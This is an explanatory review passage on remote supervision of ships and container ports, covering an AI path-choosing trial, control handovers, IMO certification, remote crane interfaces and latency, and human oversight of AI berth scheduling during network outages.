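### An AI model that chooses a safe path

Conventional collision avoidance works mainly with positions, speeds and traffic rules. It can steer around a buoy without recognising that the flag on it means divers are in the water. Christensen and colleagues tested whether *vision-language models*, AI models that process both pictures and text, could recognise such hazards and keep the ship safe until a person took over. Their system works in four steps:

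1. An alert reports that something is unusual.
2. Software identifies the water in a single camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of everything else.
3. The model receives the picture with the paths numbered. It describes the hazard and chooses a path, or chooses 0 to hold position.
4. The ship follows the path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert ends. If the model gives no valid answer, the ship holds its position.

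This design prevents the model from steering into a quay that the software has recognised. The model can still choose a path that looks clear but leads over the divers.

The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, its implications and a suitable response. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort, scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Another version of GPT-5 did the scoring. It was not shown which company's model had written each answer, but it may still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

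The models did worst on the least conspicuous hazards. Around 64 per cent of answers about diver flags fell into the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 1 per cent of those about fires. Some of the poor answers still contained sensible general advice, such as to slow down, which an operator could easily take as a sign that the model had interpreted the scene correctly.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the danger. At least 11 people marked which options were acceptable in each scene and which was best. The researchers compared these choices with those from simple rules and with the majority of three answers from GPT-5 at low effort.

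| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than either rule, but in nearly a third of the scenes it made a choice that too few people found acceptable. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error also overlap. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices left the ship an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further, so a few scenes account for much of the gain. In the first ten seconds, holding position was slightly better.

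The researchers then ran the system five times on a small research vessel, with operators in a remote centre. They triggered the alert by hand and used a version of GPT-5 that took about 30 seconds to respond. An operator who took over in 20 seconds would have been steering before the model chose a path. Christensen and colleagues therefore recommend using models that respond in under ten seconds and repeatedly reassess the scene, and keeping slower models in reserve.

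Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the scores are best read as a record of what AI could do in 2025. A better model would still need a reliable alert to start it, and the trial on the water did not test one. It would also need to see more than one forward-facing camera shows, because the safest path may lie behind the ship.

### Who is steering during a handover

The operators in those five runs wanted the display to always show who was in control. They also asked for shorter text, and for hazards to be marked in the camera picture so that they didn't have to keep looking back and forth between it and the map. Finally, they wanted to see when the system had last detected the hazard, because an old position can mislead.

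The way the vessel transfers control shows why the first request matters. When the operator moves the joystick, the software blends her command with its own:

thrust = (1 − α) × automation's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

Here α rises from 0 to 1 during the handover. If the automation pushes forward with 10 units and the operator pulls back with 10, her command has only half its weight at first, so the result is 10 − 5, or 5 units forward. Her command reduces the forward push immediately, but the net push stays forward until α reaches one third, when the two commands cancel out. She gets the full 10 units astern only at the end of the handover.

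The gradual change avoids a jolt and lets the automation resume control if the connection fails halfway through. But an operator who doesn't know about it may think the joystick is broken. The display should show how much control she has, and she should practise the transition before she needs it. For an emergency stop, designers could make the change immediate.

### Certificates for centres and ships

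In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first international code specifically for such ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. It requires human oversight and keeps the master responsible for the ship at all times, even if the master is on shore.

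The text of the code is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). The code's definition of situational awareness closely follows Endsley's three levels. A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The record accompanying each certificate describes the connection quality and any restrictions on the centre, so it would be a natural place to limit the number of ships per operator. Inspectors first test the centre and ship together. Major changes, including software updates that may affect a system's stability or compatibility, can require another survey. This partly addresses Lou and colleagues' concern about unnoticed changes in AI agents.

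Certifying each pair of centre and ship separately takes a lot of work, since three centres that can each operate the same six ships need 18 certificates. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) propose a shared database of technical and human hazards, so that assessors don't have to start again for every pair. The database is a concept that has not been trialled. It could save time on common problems such as a lost connection, but assessors would still have to look for hazards that arise only with a particular pair, such as a joystick that works differently from the one on the operator's other ships.

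Operators need qualifications too. Man and Persson's participants saw the lack of training standards for remote centres as a major barrier, although some standards do exist. Neurohr and colleagues describe a standard from DNV, a company that sets and checks technical standards for ships, and a list of skills and draft courses from a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The industry still lacks a qualification that every country recognises.

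The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code before making it binding. A working group was due to start developing the framework for this phase in December 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The current code covers only cargo ships, so it doesn't apply to ferries that carry more than 12 passengers, which international rules classify as passenger ships. Many of the ferries that companies hope to supervise from shore will therefore depend on national rules.

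## Container ports: remote cranes and AI scheduling

In some ports, the people who operate the cranes that unload ships now work in an office. Their colleagues assign berths and cranes to ships, increasingly with the help of AI. Research on remote crane operators mostly concerns cameras, displays and conventional automation. Jacobsen and colleagues focus on scheduling and use ports to illustrate what could go wrong when AI takes over decisions.

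### Thirty seconds per container

Container ports have two main kinds of crane. *Ship-to-shore cranes* stand on the quay and load and unload ships, and *stacking cranes* sort containers in the yard and move them to and from trucks. According to the manufacturer ABB, automation handles most of each crane's work, and the operator supervises and steps in only when necessary. One person can supervise about 25 automated stacking cranes. Ship-to-shore cranes usually have one operator each, because many steps still need a person.

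The number of cranes per person can be much lower. In Port Technology International's *Watch ABB's Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*, an operator in Long Beach, California, describes "babysitting 32 cranes" from three desks, or about 11 per desk. A sensible limit depends on how often the cranes need an operator and for how long. Suppose one operator handles 25 cranes and each has a problem once an hour. She is busy for 12.5 minutes an hour if each problem takes 30 seconds, but for 50 minutes if each takes two minutes, and cranes will then often have to wait.

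Karvonen and other Finnish researchers interviewed 12 people at two container terminals for articles from 2012 and 2013, which Karvonen (2019) brings together in *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems*. At one terminal, six operators drove their cranes from cabins. At the other, the cranes stacked containers automatically, and remote operators used cameras to load and unload trucks. The remote operators also had to take over the stacking if a sensor failed.

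A cabin operator followed each container for the whole trip between the stack and the truck and could see problems coming. A remote operator did only the last part of the job. One move took 30 seconds on average and appeared on her screen with no information about what had happened before. She therefore took over from the automation many times an hour and had to understand a new situation each time.

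The remote operators also had less contact with truck drivers. At the first terminal, the driver and the crane operator adjusted the truck's position together, using the crane's horn. At the second, the driver waited in a booth, and the operator usually spoke to him only when something went wrong, for example if he had forgotten to unlock a pin on the trailer. But the remote operators all sat in one room and could easily ask each other for help.

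Cabin operators worked under more time pressure and had more varied work, while remote operators faced more uncertainty. The researchers also warned of a "game effect", in which operators stop feeling that the crane on the screen is real and dangerous. The two terminals had different layouts and divided the work differently, so working remotely may not explain all the differences.

### Judging distance from a flat picture

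An operator stacking containers has to judge the distance between them, which is harder on a flat screen than from a cabin. Sitompul and Harju (2024), in *Evaluating Graphical User Interfaces for Improving Depth Perception with Remote Crane Operators*, tested three visual aids. One added a shadow beneath the container or the *spreader*, the frame that grips it. Another drew lines from its edges, and the third made the container partly transparent.

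Seven remote crane operators moved ten containers with the displays and without any aid. Compared with no aid, the shadow and the lines improved speed, stacking accuracy and ease of use, and reduced collisions and workload. This makes sense because a shadow lets the operator line up two shapes on the screen instead of estimating a distance, much as a speed bug saves a pilot from remembering a number. The participants do this job, but seven are too few to show how large the benefit would be in daily work.

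Professionals and novices can respond to the same display in opposite ways. *Human–Machine Interface for Remote Crane Operation* (Sitompul, 2022) reviewed 21 publications, only four of which concerned gantry cranes, the type that handles containers in ports. In one tower-crane experiment, the video showed a recommended lifting path and collision warnings. Five crane operators worked faster with this information, but 30 non-operators worked faster without it.

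Camera views involve a trade-off between size and coverage. In the Finnish project, six crane experts used a simulator with either two large camera views or four small ones on a 32-inch screen. The researchers reported no clear preference in their 2013 article, while Sitompul wrote in a review that the experts preferred two views because the pictures were larger. A four-to-two split among the experts could fit either description. With both layouts, they had trouble seeing what was happening in the outermost truck lanes and had to adjust the cameras.

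Karvonen concluded that the simulated workstation gave the experts a sense of control but did not meet its goals for safe operation and a feeling of presence, partly because nobody can get hurt in a simulator. The researchers counted a goal as met if the design satisfied more than half of the requirements under it. This is a poor rule for safety, since a design could pass while failing the requirement that operators can see a person in the truck lane. The project's industrial partner, the crane manufacturer Konecranes, later sold the finished system to a terminal in Surabaya, Indonesia. Karvonen spent a week there and found the users satisfied, but he gives no figures on collisions or workload.

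*The Impacts of Different Work Locations and Levels of Automation* (2022) reports interviews with eight operators at an Indonesian terminal who had used both manual cranes and remote, partly automated ones. They described good and bad effects of both the remote location and the automation.

On ship-mounted cranes, the best place for a camera depends on where the cargo is. *Enhancing Situational Awareness for Remote Control of Ship Cranes* (2024) describes a simulator that the Norwegian research institute SINTEF built to compare arrangements of cameras and other sensors. The researchers identified promising arrangements with feedback from one crane expert. The results can help decide what to test next, but they cannot show that these arrangements would make operators more aware.

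Another option is to show a three-dimensional model instead of video. *Early stage user experience design of the remote operation* describes a prototype for a reach stacker, a vehicle that lifts containers with a long arm. The operator wears a headset and sees a virtual machine in a virtual harbour. Staff at Kalmar, the manufacturer, first tried it in May 2023. A model can make depth easier to judge and show things the cameras miss, but it can also show a lane as empty when the sensors have failed to detect a person standing in it.

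### Half a second of delay

Video and commands take time to travel between the crane and the office. Fahlén, Sitompul and Lindell (2023), in *Evaluating Graphical User Interfaces for Handling Latency in Remote Crane Operation*, tested the effect of this delay with 20 people who stacked ten containers in a simulator. Only four had operated heavy machinery, such as tractors or forklifts.

One display added a "ghost", a pale copy of the spreader that moved immediately and showed where the real one would go. Another used arrows to show which command the crane was carrying out. The table gives the average time for ten containers, in seconds.

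| Delay | No aid | Ghost | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 314.5 | 319.2 | 320.0 |
| 0.5 seconds | 424.7 | 445.9 | 422.5 |
| 0.8 seconds | 494.8 | 495.6 | 515.1 |

Without an aid, half a second of delay made people 35 per cent slower, and 0.8 seconds made them 57 per cent slower. Neither display made a significant difference at any delay. With a half-second delay, people with the ghost missed the centre by an average of 52 centimetres per container instead of 40, although this difference could be chance (p = .094). They may have been watching the ghost instead of the container.

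Participants used a keyboard and could make only one movement at a time, so the figures don't apply directly to an experienced operator with joysticks. But they suggest that a terminal should buy a faster connection before it buys displays that compensate for a slow one. The one-second limit that remote pilotage specialists suggested for ships also looks too generous for cranes. Sharper video can worsen performance if it takes longer to transmit, so the Finnish researchers recommended never improving the picture at the expense of a quick response.

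### One work queue for the whole crew

A ship-to-shore crane operator depends on two colleagues. The *checker* records which containers come off the ship, and the *deckman* oversees the fastenings that hold them in place and guides the operator when there is a problem. All three have traditionally used radio and paper. *Next level remote operations*, a 2018 ABB article by Henriksson, describes software that shows them the same job list and updates it immediately. If a container is stuck, the operator can skip it and carry on while the checker, now also in the office, deals with the problem.

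This gives the crew a common picture with less talking. However, crew members may miss a changed line in a list, and they don't acknowledge it as they would a radio message. If the operator skips a container, the deckman has to know before the crane moves above him. The crew should therefore still confirm safety-critical changes aloud, as engineers and operators do on the electricity grid.

### What ports use AI for

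*Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Port Management and Operations* (Fernandes, Pequeno and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 articles published between 2021 and early 2025. The main uses of AI were forecasting when ships will arrive, assigning berths and cranes, handling containers and predicting equipment failures. *A Recent Review on Artificial Intelligence in Ports* (Ribeiro, Barata and colleagues, 2026) found similar uses in 28 articles published since 2024, as well as systems that manage truck appointments, forecast energy demand and detect damaged containers. A project with 35 partners, led by the port of Sines in Portugal, has produced a tool that identifies container damage and a system that simulates and optimises berth use.

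In their review, Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier publications reporting that errors in arrival forecasts at leading terminals in Singapore and Hamburg fell from more than 90 minutes to less than 30. Another system recognised 98 per cent of container numbers under varied lighting. They also caution that such results often depend on particular data and conditions, so other ports may not achieve them. At a terminal that handles 5,000 containers a day, a 98 per cent recognition rate would still leave 100 for people to identify.

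These figures measure accuracy and delays, not whether supervisors understand what the software is doing. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that poor data can lead to wrong recommendations, and that people are not yet routinely trained to use advanced decision-support systems. They found that AI use was most advanced in day-to-day optimisation, such as managing traffic, and more exploratory in risk assessment and strategic planning.

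### Three concerns about AI-run ports

The paper by Jacobsen and colleagues presents scenarios and a research agenda, not measurements from ports. It comes from a project on Danish and Dutch ports, for which Villum Fonden granted almost four million Danish kroner. According to the foundation's *Strategic Artificial Intelligence in Logistics* (2024), the researchers will study how AI can support people's decisions in ports that already use it, and what prevents this in less digital ports.

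Their first concern is that several AI systems may make decisions without a common frame. One may assign berths, another cranes and a third truck appointments. If the first moves a ship to another berth and the others don't adjust, the cranes and trucks will wait in the wrong place. Each plan is reasonable by itself, as were the two facilities' routes around the thunderstorm near Newark. A supervisor who sees only the results may override a decision without understanding why it was made.

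The second concern is that software may keep giving weight to old records, whereas people forget details that no longer matter. In the paper's example, an AI continues to favour a crane because it used to be reliable, although recent maintenance records show wear.

The third concern is that the port may lose contact with its remote supervisors because of a network fault, a cyberattack or extreme weather. Many AI systems then stop, wait or follow a fixed procedure. In a busy port, stopping causes congestion, and a fixed procedure does not account for a storm or a ship in distress.

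### Three ships and two berths

An invented example shows how the proposed remedies would work and where they might fail. Three container ships delayed by a storm all reach the port at 6:00. Ship A needs 600 crane moves, and ships B and C need 300 each. Berth 1 has three cranes and berth 2 has two, and each crane makes 25 moves an hour. The software searches for the plan that minimizes the ships' total hours in port.

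| Plan | Cranes working at berth 1 | Total time in port | Ship A finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: B, then A at berth 1; C at berth 2 | Three | 22 hours | 18:00 |
| | Two | 30 hours | Midnight |
| 2: A at berth 1; B, then C at berth 2 | Three | 26 hours | 14:00 |
| | Two | 30 hours | 18:00 |

At 5:00 the software recommends plan 1. Jacobsen and colleagues note that research on explaining AI often focuses on justifying decisions after they are made. They would like operators to negotiate a plan before it takes effect, by adding constraints the software has to respect. Here the supervisor has just heard by phone that the last freight train of the day needs ship A's containers and leaves at 20:00. She enters this as a constraint, and the software confirms plan 1 because ship A should finish at 18:00.

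However, one of the cranes at berth 1 broke down yesterday, and the software still counts it as working. With only two cranes, ship A will finish at midnight and miss the train. The plan that the supervisor worked out with the software cannot work, and she may now trust it more because she helped to make it.

Negotiation also takes time, which is acceptable for a berth plan made an hour ahead but not for a crane move that lasts 30 seconds. Air traffic controllers in the CODA workshops wanted up to 15 seconds to refuse help with a minor task. The designers must also decide what happens if the supervisor misses the deadline: either her silence counts as agreement, as it does in CODA's strongest mode, or three ships have to wait for her answer.

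Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that AI could also communicate through conversation, discreet notifications or sounds from a particular direction. Sounds could distract a supervisor who spends much of the morning on the phone, just as AISA's spoken messages distracted controllers.

### Correcting what the software remembers

Jacobsen and colleagues propose letting people view, question and edit an AI's memory. In the example, the supervisor could open the estimate for the third crane, see that it is based on six months of past performance and mark it as out of date. The software would recalculate and show that both plans now take 30 hours in total. She would choose plan 2 because only that plan gets ship A's containers to the train.

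This works only if she suspects something is wrong with the crane. The software might therefore offer "forgetting suggestions", which prompt her to consider whether an old pattern should still affect its decisions. These would add to her work at a busy time and could annoy her, as the regular questions annoyed some participants in the Delft experiment.

Another possibility is for the software to forget gradually by giving recent information more weight:

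new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest result

If w is 0.3 and the broken crane made no moves yesterday, its estimated rate falls from 25 to 17.5 moves an hour. Berth 1 would then appear to manage 67.5 moves an hour, and ship A to finish at 19:20. That is still in time for the train, so the recommendation would still be wrong despite the better estimate.

A direct link to the maintenance records would solve this problem without any editing or forgetting. The paper's crane example likewise shows a failure to connect two databases as much as a failure to forget. Editing by hand is more useful for knowledge that no database contains, such as a pilot's remark that one berth is difficult in a north wind.

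Forgetting can also do harm. A record of a crane's brakes sticking in severe frost looks irrelevant in July but could prevent an accident in January. Letting people mark records as inactive, with their name and reason, would be safer than letting them delete records. It would also help the next shift understand why the software had changed its recommendations. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest a shared history of disruptions and decisions that staff and AI could both add to, though somebody would have to keep it accurate.

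### Fifty minutes without supervisors

At 11:40 the port loses its connection to the supervisors. Ship B will leave berth 2 at noon, and ship C is waiting to replace it. At 11:50 another ship, D, reports engine trouble and asks for a berth. If the software stops, berth 2 stays empty after ship B leaves, and if it keeps to the schedule, ship C gets the berth and ship D has to wait outside.

Jacobsen and colleagues want an AI that can adapt in such cases, here by giving ship D the berth and asking ship C to wait. They argue that authority should shift gradually, with the AI signalling what it is taking over. For example, the port could let the AI only continue existing work for the first ten minutes, and after that let it change the order of waiting ships. The port might never let it send a ship to another port without approval from someone on site.

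A single crane can have a simpler fallback than a scheduling system because stopping it delays only one ship. *A 3D World Interpreter System for Safe Autonomous Crane Operation* describes an AI-based ship crane that looks for people nearby and can make an emergency stop while alerting the remote operator. Stopping a scheduling system can delay every ship in the port, so the case for letting AI act alone is stronger in scheduling, although its mistakes there also affect more people.

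The main danger is that it acts on old information. Suppose the last wind report arrived at 11:00, and the wind crosses the safe limit for berthing once every three hours on average, at random times. The chance that it has not crossed the limit since the report is:

P = e^(−t/180)

Here t is the age of the report in minutes. The probability is about 95 per cent after 10 minutes but only 70 per cent by 12:05, when ship D is ready to enter and the report is 65 minutes old. An AI that treated the last report as current would be much too confident.

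Jacobsen and colleagues propose that the AI should express its uncertainty and ask a person to validate doubtful decisions after reconnection. Validation then is too late if ship D has already berthed in a dangerous wind, so the uncertainty also has to limit what the AI may do during the outage. Below a certain confidence, it could choose only actions that people can easily reverse, or ask the pilot or harbour staff to check the wind, since they may still be reachable when the remote office is not.

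Giving the AI more authority during outages raises two further objections that are harder to answer. It could make attacks more attractive, because an attacker who cut the connection would put the port into a mode in which supervisors can't intervene. The port's fallback plan may also conflict with a ship's. If an autonomous ship responds to the same outage by holding its position in the channel, a port system that has just assigned it a berth may send other traffic towards it. Ports and ship operators would need to test their fallback plans together.

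### Reading the log after reconnection

The connection returns at 12:30. The supervisor needs to know what has changed, which decisions she can still reverse and who is in charge of each ship. Jacobsen and colleagues propose an interactive log in which people can review, adjust or override what the AI did. In the example, it might contain three entries:

| Time | Decision | Basis | Can she change it? |
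|---|---|---|---|
| 11:52 | Ship C waits outside the port | Ship D's request for a berth | Yes |
| 12:05 | Ship D gets berth 2 | Pilot's wind check; last forecast from 11:00 | Only by moving a ship with engine trouble |
| 12:15 | Ship C's trucks come three hours later | Estimated repair time for ship D | Yes, until the drivers set out |

The third entry is the most urgent, because the repair estimate may be wrong and drivers will soon act on it. It would come last in a chronological log. A short list of decisions that need her attention, with the full history available underneath, would help the supervisor more. She also needs a live picture of the port, since even a perfect record of what happened at 12:05 doesn't show where the ships are now.

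While she catches up, the AI should keep control of manoeuvres already under way until she explicitly takes them over. Otherwise, they might both give ship C instructions. Like Newark's controllers when their radios came back, she should also contact the ships and the pilot before she changes anything important.

A log also contains only what the software recorded. If its sensors missed a damaged fender at berth 2, the damage will not appear in the log, even if the confidence figures are accurate. Researchers could test the effect of such gaps by simulating an outage and leaving one important event out of the log. Some supervisors would receive the log, some a live picture and some both, and all would answer the same questions about the port before resuming control. The supervisors with the log might well answer fastest, but researchers should also count how many of them notice the missing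 event.
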